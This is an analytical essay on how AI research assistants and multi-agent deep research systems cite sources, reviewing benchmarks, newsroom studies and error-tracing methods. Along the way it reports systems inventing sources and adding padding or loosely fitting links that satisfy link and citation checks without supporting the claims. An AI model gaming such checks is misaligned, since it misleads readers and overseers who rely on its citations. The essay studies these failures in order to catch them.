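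Rao and colleagues call their figures for invented addresses a lower bound, which seems too confident, because a real page missing from the incomplete archive would count as invented. Their comparison between kinds of system also needs care. Two deep research systems together invented 10.7 percent of their addresses, against 4.8 percent for eight models with simple web search. But nearly three-quarters of the deep research addresses came from Google's system, which invented 13.3 percent. OpenAI's invented 3.5 percent, a lower rate than six of the eight models with simple web search.

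Invented links can themselves do harm. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) catalogues errors that journalists at public broadcasters found in AI assistants. It reports that Google's Gemini gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK links to NRK articles that didn't exist. NRK worried that readers who followed such links on a divisive subject would think it had quietly deleted its coverage.

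Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line program that tests web addresses and let three models use it while answering questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For another 10 to 20 percent of addresses, the program couldn't tell whether the link worked, often because the site blocked it or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged.

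The experiment measured only whether the links worked. A model can pass that check by replacing a dead link with a working one on the same subject, even if the new page doesn't support the sentence.

A freshness check catches old pages. When the BBC asked Microsoft's Copilot about bird flu, the answer described a vaccine trial as "underway in Oxford". The source was a BBC page from 2006, which any sensible age limit would have excluded.

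### An official page with a different date

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) tested four deep research systems on the kind of company report that stock analysts write for investors. One AI report stated that in February 2024 the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, accepted commitments from Amazon about its marketplace and closed its investigation. The report cited the CMA's page about the case, but the timetable on that page lists "CMA commitments decision published and investigation closed" under 3 November.

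The sentence passes a format check because its citation has the required form, and it passes a link check because the page opens. It would probably also pass a check on the site's reputation, because the page is the regulator's own record on a government website. It would probably pass a relevance check as well, which uses a model to test whether the page and the sentence are about the same subject.

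The freshness check doesn't help, whether its age limit is strict or loose. The report dealt with a company's prospects in 2025, so a thirty-day limit might well have rejected a page about a closed case, even though no better source exists. A looser limit would have accepted both the page and the wrong date.

The entailment test catches the error at once, because the evidence span is one row of a timetable and the months, November and February, don't match. The extract in the paper gives no year, but the claim would be wrong in any year. A person could do this test in under a minute if they read the page rather than just checking that it opened.

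A link check isn't a reliable guide to truth, since the false claim about the CMA passes it. Haque and colleagues also found a true claim that fails. The report correctly valued the software company Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at about $35 billion, but linked to a page that had never existed. Another report said Amazon had about 10.6 billion shares outstanding. Other sources supported that figure, but the page the report cited, about Amazon's first-quarter earnings, didn't mention the number of shares.

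Link problems and unsupported claims can even move in opposite directions. Haque and colleagues had each system write reports in the style of two research firms. When Gemini switched from the first style to the second, the share of claims with generic, changing or inaccessible links rose from 13 to 43 percent. The share of claims missing from their cited pages fell from 17 to 12 percent. An operator who watched only the links would have thought Gemini had become much worse, and one who watched only the unsupported claims would have thought it had improved. (Some unsupported claims may simply have ended up behind links that nobody could open.)

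A strict format check can also reject good work. The professional analysts' reports often had no citations, so a rule requiring a citation in every paragraph would have rejected them. Yet a model judge rated the better-known firm's reports above those from all four AI systems.

### Fourteen models with working links

These are single cases. Onweller and colleagues measured how often a working link leads to a page that doesn't support the claim. They gave 14 models the same task of writing cited reports using web search. For each sentence and each page it cited, they recorded whether the link worked. A model judge then decided whether the page was on the right subject and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

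| Model | Questions answered with valid citations | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
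| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

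For the 11 commercial models, more than 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent of cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the models' sentences. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 tests, but its cited pages supported fewer than half of its sentences.

The link scores don't help much in choosing between models either. GPT-5.4 scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on links and slightly lower on relevance, but 29 percentage points lower on support.

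In a second test, Onweller and colleagues varied how much two of the models could search by changing the maximum number of tool calls (uses of a tool such as a search engine).

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: page supports the facts | Claude Opus 4.6: page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
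| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, an average of 42 points. The paper gives this average as "42%", which is easy to misread as a relative fall. In relative terms, support fell by 79 percent for GPT-5.4 and by 28 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

At least 92 percent of links worked at every setting, and the relevance scores hardly changed. An operator might let an agent search for longer, hoping for a better report, see that the links still worked, and never learn that support had fallen.

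### Problems with the support scores

The support scores are probably too low, because Onweller and colleagues' program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose an agent writes, "Flour millers had a good quarter. Higher prices helped. Harrow Mills reported net income of $56 million." If the only link, at the end, is to the company's press release, the judge tests all three sentences against it. The release supports the last one but may not mention the industry, so a reasonable paragraph could score one out of three.

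This rule could also distort the model ranking, because a model that puts a link after every sentence loses less from it than one that cites once per paragraph. Some of the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini may therefore come from how often each one cites its sources.

The judge gives a zero if the page contradicts the sentence, doesn't contain the fact or leaves it uncertain. Onweller and colleagues call the result "factual accuracy", but it is closer to citation precision. GPT-5.4 scored 48 percent, but some of the other 52 percent of its sentences may be true.

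The relevance scores have a different weakness, as the judge received only 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps 800 words. That is usually enough to tell what an article is about, but in a long government report the relevant chapter could come well after the cutoff. If the fact check used the same shortened text, it would have marked many supported facts as missing, but the paper gives a limit only for relevance.

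The sample may also be smaller than the paper states. It reports 130 research questions, but every figure in the column for valid citations is a multiple of one-thirtieth, and several are impossible with 130 questions. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 is listed at 83.3 percent, which is 25 successes out of 30, but 108 out of 130 would be 83.1 percent and 109 would be 83.8. The real number could also be 60 or 120, but 30 fits best with GPT-5 Mini's 1,272 cited passages, which would be about 42 per report with 30 questions and ten with 130. If there were only 30 questions, Pixtral Large's scores come from five reports.

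The paper gives no sample sizes for its test of search depth. GPT-5.4's starting score of 78.6 percent could be 110 sentences out of 140 or 11 out of 14, and its sudden drop between 100 and 150 tool calls might come from a few bad reports. It seems likely that support does fall with more searching, because both models declined and Claude Opus 4.6 did so more steadily, but the 42-point average is much less certain.

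The researchers work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, which sells auditing and business advice and so has some interest in showing that AI output needs checking. They reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand but don't report how often they agreed with it. The gap between links and support is too large for these problems to explain away, but the exact percentages are much less trustworthy.

### Why another benchmark gives 78 to 94 percent

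*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the 100 research questions that Rao and colleagues used, and of some of those in Onweller and colleagues' test. It also measures citation accuracy. Rao and colleagues give the range for that measure as 78 to 94 percent, which looks far better than 39 to 77 percent, but they leave out three Perplexity models that scored 39, 49 and 74 percent. The four deep research systems scored between 78 and 90 percent.

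The scores are higher partly because of which sentences are tested. Du and colleagues use a model to extract each statement with the URL cited for it, and merge statements that repeat the same fact from the same page. They don't describe applying a citation to the whole passage before it. In the Harrow Mills paragraph, their method would probably test only the sentence about net income, and the score would be one out of one.

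These checks also average scores by report. Suppose an agent writes one report with two citations, both good, and another with 100 citations, 50 of them good. The reports score 100 and 50 percent, for an average of 75. Counting all the citations together gives 52 out of 102, or 51 percent. If long reports have worse citations, averaging by report overstates the share of good citations.

The two teams also tested different things. Du and colleagues evaluated the spring 2025 versions of finished products such as OpenAI's and Google's deep research tools. Onweller and colleagues tested newer models in their own agent, which may handle citations less carefully than a company's product does.

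It's also unclear how much dead links count against a system. Google's deep research tool scored 81.4 percent for citation accuracy on the benchmark, yet 18.5 percent of the addresses it cited didn't load when Rao and colleagues tried them. If every dead link counted as a failure, nearly every page that loaded must have supported its claim, which would be remarkable. Some pages may have disappeared between the two tests, but Rao and colleagues found that 13.3 percent of the addresses had probably never existed. They suspect that such benchmarks overestimate reliability by assuming that the pages can be retrieved.

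In the benchmark's favour, its judge agreed with 96 percent of human "support" verdicts and 92 percent of human "not support" verdicts when Du and colleagues tested it on 100 pairs of statements and pages. Researchers still use the measure, for example in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026).

Scores differ on other tests, such as DRACO, a February 2026 benchmark that Rao and colleagues cite, where the best system reached 65 percent for citation quality. An operator comparing two suppliers' citation scores should therefore ask how each supplier chose the sentences, averaged the results and treated dead links, because the comparison may mean very little without those details.

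### What journalists found

Model judges scored all of these citation tests, but journalists read the answers for EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Some broadcasters added their own questions, which brought the total to more than 3,000 answers. The main results are based on 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

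The journalists found at least one significant problem, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader, in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, followed by inaccuracies at 20 percent and missing context at 14 percent. An answer could have more than one problem.

Gemini accounted for much of this. It had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with a significant problem would have been about 34 percent.

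These are rates per answer, so they can't be compared directly with the rates per citation in the other studies. The broadcasters also began their questions by asking the assistants to use the broadcaster's own journalism where possible, which few ordinary users would do. This gave the assistants more chances to credit a broadcaster with things it hadn't reported. And the broadcasters had a stake in the result, since they want regulators to act.

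The assistants had improved somewhat since a similar BBC study a few months earlier. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent. The 45 percent figure isn't comparable because it includes 21 other broadcasters. The share of questions the assistants refused also fell, from 3 percent in the BBC's first study to 0.5 percent in the larger one, so they weren't improving by avoiding hard questions. All of these figures are about 18 months old, and the companies have since released much stronger models.

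The sourcing problems that the EBU and BBC reported include answers with no sources, which a format check would find, and invented addresses, which a link check would find. They also include working links to pages that don't contain the claim, which both checks would miss. The headline results don't give a separate rate for each type of problem.

An example in the EBU toolkit shows the kind of error these checks miss. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items", and cited a White House page. According to that page, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. The page was official and on the right subject, but Gemini had misunderstood it.

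ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events that researchers analysed in 2024, or 11 percent. According to the source, only 29 of the events had enough data to judge, so the real proportion was 25 out of 29, or 86 percent. Both of ChatGPT's counts were on the page, so even someone who searched for them might have approved the sentence.

Some of the working links led to unsuitable sources, which a link check would not catch. Perplexity cited *De Speld*, a Dutch satirical site, on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. In an answer about Greenland, Gemini cited a shared Gemini conversation.

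### Links to fill a quota

A model can pass a link check by adding links that a story doesn't need. A leaked prompt from Space Daily, a space news site, specified "4-5 inline hyperlinks" regardless of how many sources a story needed. A story based on one press release needs one link, so the model would have to find three or four more. It could link to an agency's home page, an encyclopedia article or an older story on roughly the same subject. All the links would open, and the story would pass both a format check and a link check.

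The instruction alone doesn't prove that any of Space Daily's links were bad, but AI assistants pad their answers with irrelevant or unused sources. When NRK asked Perplexity how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar, it listed 19 addresses but referred to only three of them in the answer, according to the EBU toolkit. For the Belgian broadcaster VRT, it answered a question about renaming the Gulf of Mexico with nine VRT sources, including a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak.

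Padding an answer with extra links makes it look better researched but also makes it harder to check. A reader who wants to confirm the death toll may have to open up to 19 pages, instead of the one they would open if the assistant linked only to the page that contains the figure.

Tests of AI systems can encourage the same habit. In Onweller and colleagues' study, the instructions required every model to use a citation format and do a minimum amount of searching, so the commercial models unsurprisingly did well on format. An instruction to cite is easy to follow and check. It is just as easy to tell a model to cite only pages that support the sentence, but someone has to read those pages to check whether it did.

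### Three meanings of "recent"

A freshness check usually covers the date of the page. News also depends on the date of the event and the period when a fact is true, and all three can differ. Quakebot's false report in 2017 came from a new alert about an earthquake in 1925. The Amazon page, however old, was the right source for the date the investigation closed, and the error was in the date of the event.

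Facts that expire are the hardest to handle. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Copilot what NATO does, Copilot said the alliance had 30 members and Sweden hadn't joined. It had accurately reported a 2023 CBC article, but Sweden had since joined and NATO had 32 members. The answer passes an entailment test because the article supports it, but a freshness check with a one-year age limit would have caught the error.

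The opposite happened when Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, asked ChatGPT in May 2025 who the Pope was. ChatGPT answered Francis, who had died. The page it cited correctly named Leo XIV, so the page would have passed a freshness check. The outdated information probably came from the model's training data. The entailment test would have caught this error. DW, the German international broadcaster, reports a similar mistake in the same study, where an assistant said Jens Stoltenberg was NATO's secretary general after Mark Rutte had taken over.

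No single age limit suits every fact. Apart from sourcing, the journalists found significant problems in 47 percent of the answers about the death toll in Myanmar and 9 percent of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A death toll can be out of date within hours, so a thirty-day limit is far too long. But the number of host countries stayed the same for years, so the same limit would have rejected pages that were still accurate.

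Software can catch some of these errors by comparing dates in the text with the date of writing. In June 2025, Copilot answered that two NASA astronauts "are expected to return to Earth in February", although they were already back. A program that flags past dates given for events described as upcoming would have caught the error without opening any source.

Writing the date into the claim also helps. "NATO had 30 members at the start of 2023" will stay true, unlike "NATO has 30 members", which is now false, and it shows readers how old the information is. But someone who wants to know the membership today still needs a newer page, and an agent that has found one clear answer in a respectable article has little reason to look for one.

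## At which step does an agent introduce an unsupported claim?

A link to the wrong page doesn't show which part of the system made the mistake. Suppose a deep research report states that Harrow Mills' net income rose 12 percent to $56 million because of higher flour prices, and links to a press release that never mentions flour prices. The searcher, which retrieves and condenses pages, may have made up the reason, or the researcher may have done so when writing notes from the searcher's results. The orchestrator may also have found the reason in a reliable trade magazine and left out the link. An engineer would fix each of these errors differently.

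Hirsch and colleagues tell these cases apart by comparing each agent's output with the material that agent received, which requires much less reading than checking every source page used for the report.

### Testing one agent against its own inputs

The test takes one sentence at a time, and a language model makes the judgements.

1. The model copies out every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. A program confirms that the passages really appear there, and an entailment test checks whether together they establish the sentence. If they don't, the error is a hallucination.
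2. The model works out which citations belong to each passage. The test then discards passages without any and repeats the entailment test. If the remaining passages no longer establish the sentence, the error is reliance on uncited input.
3. The model looks for the sentence's own citations. If it has none, the error is uncited output.
4. The test keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence, and checks entailment one last time. A failure here means insufficient citations.

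The Harrow Mills sentence can fail at any of these steps. If nothing in the orchestrator's notes mentions flour prices, the sentence is a hallucination. If a note gives flour prices as the reason but has no link, the sentence relies on uncited input. If that note links to the trade magazine but the sentence links only to the press release, the sentence has insufficient citations. If the note has that link but the sentence has none, the sentence is uncited output.

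In a real example from AI-Q, a system from the chip company Nvidia, a researcher agent wrote that the accounting firm PwC was investing $1 billion in AI, about 0.5 percent of its annual fee income. The press release it cited supports the $1 billion, but the percentage came from other documents that the agent didn't cite.

"Hallucination" here means a claim that is not in the agent's inputs, even if the cited source supports it. One AI-Q sentence about food safety in Japan contained two points that were nowhere in the orchestrator's notes, but the article it cited discussed some of them, so a reader who followed the link might have found part of the sentence supported. An agent can also pass the test while repeating a claim that another agent made up, because the test doesn't check whether the agent's inputs are correct.

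To check the method, Hirsch and colleagues had graduate students label 50 sentences from AI-Q, two students to a sentence, with a third settling disagreements. The method's label matched the students' label 76 percent of the time. The students sometimes disagreed with each other, so some of the remaining 24 percent reflects how hard the task is. The sample is small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from the low 60s to the high 80s, and none of the sentences came from the other two systems in the study.

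### Error rates for each agent

The study covers three systems that led the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard for open-source software in May 2026. Each system worked on 20 of the benchmark's English research questions, and the researchers sampled up to ten sentences per agent from each run. The table includes between 110 and 200 sentences for each agent and leaves out searchers' word-for-word excerpts.

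| System | Agent | Model | Sentences with an error | Share of the final report's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% | 0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher (several pages) | Tavily search service | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | 47.4% |
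| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher (one page) | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher (one page) | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% | 0% |

Agents were most accurate when summarizing a single page. MS-Agent's searcher made one error in 110 sentences, and even TrajectoryKit's small model got 85 percent right. AI-Q's searcher, which combines the top three search results, got 62 percent wrong.

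Merging pages probably contributes to the errors. In TrajectoryKit, the same small model got 15 percent of sentences wrong when condensing one page and 50 percent wrong when writing a researcher's notes from several. The researcher also had to run the searches and choose the pages, so merging may not explain the whole difference. Comparing AI-Q's summaries with the other searchers' work is a less fair test, because the summaries come from a commercial search service with its own model.

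Differences between models also complicate the comparison between roles. AI-Q and MS-Agent give their strongest models to the orchestrator and weaker ones to the agents that read the web. Hallucinations made up 79 percent of the AI-Q researcher's errors but only 31 percent of its orchestrator's. The orchestrator's share may be lower because it runs on GPT-5.2, a better model, and not because assembling a report is easier than taking notes. TrajectoryKit supports this explanation, since hallucinations dominate at every stage there, including the orchestrator. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Running AI-Q with GPT-5.2 in every role would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of the role.

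### Why the orchestrator gets most of the blame

The last column of the table comes from tracing errors backwards. The method starts with a sentence in the finished report that its cited pages don't support and runs the local test on the orchestrator. If the orchestrator fails, the method attributes the error to it and stops. Otherwise, the method follows the evidence spans back to the agent that wrote them and tests that agent, continuing until it finds an error or reaches an original page.

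In AI-Q, this analysis attributed 200 errors to the orchestrator and 35 to the researcher. The percentages imply one more error, from the searcher. The orchestrator accounts for 85 percent of the final errors and the researcher for only 15 percent, even though 71 percent of the researcher's sentences were wrong, more than twice the orchestrator's rate.

Much of this comes from the orchestrator's position. It writes the final text, so each of its mistakes reaches the reader, whereas a bad sentence in a researcher's note does no harm if the orchestrator never uses it. The numbers fit fairly well. AI-Q's citation recall was 58.7 percent, which means that about 41 of every 100 sentences needing a citation failed. An orchestrator that gets 31 percent of its sentences wrong could account for about three-quarters of those on its own. (MS-Agent is less tidy. Its orchestrator's 17 percent error rate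 is too low to explain half the failures in a report where 71 of every 100 sentences fail.)

The result also depends on where the search stops. Suppose the researcher invents the 12 percent rise, and the orchestrator copies it but drops the link. The orchestrator fails the local test, so the search stops before it reaches the researcher. A method that worked forwards from the web pages would attribute the error to the researcher. The 84.7 percent figure is therefore a good guide to where the last mistake happened, but not to how many errors would remain if the orchestrator were perfect.

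Tracing errors forwards gives a different picture. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) audited six deep research systems on 100 questions chosen because they tend to cause hallucinations. They linked each false claim to later claims and steps that seemed to depend on it. In Google's and OpenAI's systems, more than 57 percent of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the run. This is compatible with blaming the orchestrator, because this study looks for the start of the chain of errors and the other looks for the end. Fewer than 2 percent of the planning steps in any system built on an earlier hallucination, so such chains were less common, at least in planning, than the paper's term "domino effect" suggests.

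The kind of error matters more to readers than its origin. About 70 percent of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors concerned citations, so good evidence may exist that the reader can't find. MS-Agent's final report sometimes cited the ID numbers of its internal notes, which are useless to anyone outside the system. TrajectoryKit was much worse, because 95 percent of its final errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator repeatedly attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit's citation recall was 7.1 percent, yet its score for report quality was competitive with MS-Agent's.

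### From a search summary to the finished report

The invented Space Force commitment to share data began with an AI-Q search for news about an office coordinating activity between the Earth and the Moon. The searcher wrote in its summary that officials had promised to share tracking data with NASA, allies and civilian groups, and that an engine test for a project called Oracle-M had "confirmed" that the data would go into joint databases. None of the retrieved pages contained either claim.

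The researcher shortened the claim to an unqualified statement that the office "will integrate SSA data into joint databases" (SSA stands for space situational awareness) and attached the links that came with the summary. The orchestrator's final version referred more cautiously to "plans to integrate tracking data into shared SSA databases" and included three links to real pages.

Only the searcher fails the local test. The researcher and the orchestrator pass because each repeated what it had received and kept the links. This chain may be the only one of its kind in the sample, though Hirsch and colleagues present it as representative, since the searcher seems to account for just one of AI-Q's 236 final errors.

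The claim also became vaguer as agents passed it on, which made it harder to catch. The same thing happened in another chain, where a researcher invented a procedure for scheduling changes to the size of a group of computers in Google's cloud, using commands that don't exist. A programmer who tried them would have found out within a minute. The orchestrator summarized the procedure as "scheduled bounds on node pools via managed capabilities", which included no commands to test.

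### Two repairs

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 questions. One removed the researchers' notes and gave the orchestrator only the source snippets, which are passages copied from the pages the notes cited. The snippets were AI-Q's most reliable material, and only 3.8 percent lacked necessary context. The orchestrator had already been receiving them at the end of each note, so any benefit came from removing the notes.

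The other change added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use information "which is not backed by citations".

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Source snippets instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction against uncited information | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

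Both repairs raised recall by about five points and left the quality score unchanged. They take little effort and are worth trying, but the paper calls the gains substantial on weak evidence. The ± figures are standard errors, and a five-point gain is only about as large as the uncertainty in the difference between two such scores. The original system's recall was also nearly six points lower on the 20 questions in the main study, so changing the questions moved the score more than either repair did. A question-by-question comparison might show a clearer effect, but the paper doesn't report one.

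The instruction did change the kinds of errors the orchestrator made. Uncited output fell from 48 to 13 percent of them. But citation errors overall fell only from 70 to 60 percent, so the combined share of the other two types must have roughly doubled. The orchestrator seems to have often followed the instruction by adding a link that didn't cover the whole sentence.

The researcher's share of the final errors rose from 15 to 23 percent. The gain in recall implies only about 14 percent fewer errors in total, so the number traced to the researcher would have risen by about a third, as we would expect if missing links had been hiding its mistakes. A drop in the orchestrator's errors alone would not explain that increase, though it would raise the researcher's share. This estimate is rough because the recall scores and the tracing may cover different questions.

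### What repeated rewriting does to a text

Other experiments from 2026 test rewriting alone, without web search. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models documents to edit and then asked them to undo each edit. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document.

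After 20 edits, the three best models had lost an average of 25 percent of the content, as measured by a scoring program written for each kind of document. Earnings statements were among the weaker areas. About 80 percent of the loss came suddenly, in round trips (an edit and its reversal) that lowered the document's score by at least ten points. GPT-5.4 had at least one such failure in 55 percent of its runs and none in the rest, so an operator who looked at two or three documents could easily have seen nothing wrong.

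The best models mostly garbled content, while the weaker ones mostly deleted it. A garbled figure is worse for a news summary because a reader can't tell it from a correct one. But the test involved demanding edits to whole documents, and a research agent passes its notes along only a few times. The models also date from early 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI's improved from 15 to 72 percent on the test in 16 months.

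Unsupported detail can also accumulate as text passes from one model to the next. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) started with claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted and passed each through five small models. They asked every model for a "concise verified summary" but gave it no evidence to verify the claim with. In a chain of five different models, the unsupported share of the text rose from 6 percent after the first model to 59 percent after the last. The largest increase, from 15 to 47 percent, came at Mistral 7B, so a single weak model may have caused much of the rise.

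Cao and Dou then sent each claim with a record of its source, evidence, support status and history. The unsupported share after five models fell sharply, to 3 percent. But the models also had to return the claim in a fixed form, which probably encouraged copying, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the form from the effect of the record. The original claim also stopped growing, but it was no better supported at the end than at the start.

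Rewriting can also remove doubt. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports up to five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 percent of the sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. If a study found that a drug "may" help and an agent's report states that it helps, that claim is unsupported even if every name and number is right.

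Readers may not notice any of this. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports an experiment in which people read either an original text or a version that AI had rewritten 100 times. Readers found the rewritten text more polished and credible, although its factual information had degraded. No research system rewrites its notes close to 100 times, but the result is a good reason not to judge a report by how well it reads.

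### Writing from notes of notes

If each rewrite does some damage, going back to the original material each time should help. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the players had to work out. In a chain of eight agents, each played once and left a 300-character note for the next. The eighth agent did about as well as a single agent with a full memory had done by its fourth game. For two of the six models, the match came at a somewhat earlier point in the single agent's run.

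Liu then let the note writer read the complete record of all earlier games, while the next player still received only 300 characters. On the ten games where each model had lost most, access to the full record recovered 70 and 82 percent of the loss for the two strongest models. For the one that played all 56 games this way, it recovered about 61 percent. Asking for a better note, for example one that separated confirmed rules from open questions, helped little. When a note misstated a rule, the next note repeated the mistake about half the time or more and corrected it in no more than a fifth of cases.

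The games differ from news research, where a page usually states the fact and the agent only has to pass it on. But some facts matter only in combination with others. A researcher condensing the Harrow Mills press release might leave out the $10 million warehouse sale because it looks minor. If another researcher then finds an analyst who thinks the mill's ordinary business is shrinking, the orchestrator can't connect that view to the sale. It would need the press release or a note written by someone who had seen both documents.

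Newsrooms face a similar risk when people write from summaries. Vandermeersch relied on summaries of long reports, then published quotations nobody had said. This risk is lower at Cleveland.com's rewrite desk because the reporter still has the original notes. An orchestrator that receives only other agents' notes has no original material to check them against.

There is little evidence on how much people lose at each step, so the comparison shouldn't go much further. Liu cites a 2021 experiment in which chains of people passed on messages about unfamiliar video games and learned about as well as individuals who could keep playing. Those players could pass on a route through the game, but Liu's agents could not because the layout changed every time. Belem and colleagues found that published news versions of scientific findings changed the expressed certainty in 24 percent of cases, compared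 with 44 to 75 percent for models asked to rewrite the same findings as news. The journalists had their own aims and may have had information beyond the single sentence the models received, so the gap may not fairly measure skill.

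## Which checks catch claims that the sources do not support?

An editor or a separate program can check an orchestrator's report against the original documents, even when the orchestrator has seen only other agents' notes. Some errors are much easier to find this way than others. Software can compare two dates almost instantly, but it may take a person who knows the subject to notice that a summary left out something important.

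### Six claims about Harrow Mills

Suppose Harrow Mills issues this press release:

> Harrow Mills earned net income of $56 million in the second quarter, compared with $50 million a year earlier. This includes a gain of $10 million from selling a warehouse. Revenue was $412 million, compared with $398 million a year earlier. The company will pay a dividend of 15 cents per share on 15 September. Finance chief Dana Cole said a new mill could open in March. Chief executive Ruth Bell thanked the staff.

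An AI agent summarizes it:

> Harrow Mills earned $56 million in the second quarter. Profit rose 12 percent because of higher flour prices. Revenue was $398 million. Shareholders will receive a dividend on 25 September. Chief executive Ruth Bell said a new mill will open in March.

The checker splits the summary into six claims, counting the rise and its cause in the second sentence separately. It also fills in missing context, so "Revenue was $398 million" becomes "Harrow Mills' revenue in the second quarter was $398 million".

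Splitting a summary into parts helps because people who judge the whole tend to approve it if most of it is right. *Averaging Bias* looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which five model judges had all flagged the same sentence or sentences. A reviewer checked 78 flagged sentences against the sources and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful.

The checker needs to fetch the saved press release rather than rely on the agent's notes about it. Rasheed and colleagues point out that AI reviewers often work from the same evidence as the AI writer, so they confirm that the draft is consistent but miss errors from earlier steps. If nobody saved the release, all six claims fail the check.

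To find **evidence spans**, a model copies out the passage that seems to support each claim, and a program checks that the passage is in the release. The model finds nothing about flour prices.

**A program can compare numbers, units, dates and names by rule.** It needs to allow for different ways of writing the same number. *FAITH* (2025) converts both numbers to the same scale, rounds them to the precision of the less precise one and then compares the units. If the release had given net income as $56,214 thousand, "$56 million" would still match. The program also divides 56 by 50 and confirms the 12 percent rise. The dividend date fails because the release gives 15 September.

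The revenue claim is harder to check because $398 million does appear in the release, but as last year's revenue. A program that only searches for the number will approve the claim. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own detection method, which can miss an invented value that happens to match an unrelated number. *NumTrace* (2026), a test of AI agents that answer questions about company filings, therefore separately checks whether the digits are right and whether the number refers to what the claim states. Here the program needs the full context to compare "a year earlier" with "in the second quarter".

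An entailment test checks whether the source supports each remaining claim. A person or a model judge reads the claim about flour prices and finds that the release doesn't support it. A reader would probably have believed it, since flour prices matter to a miller.

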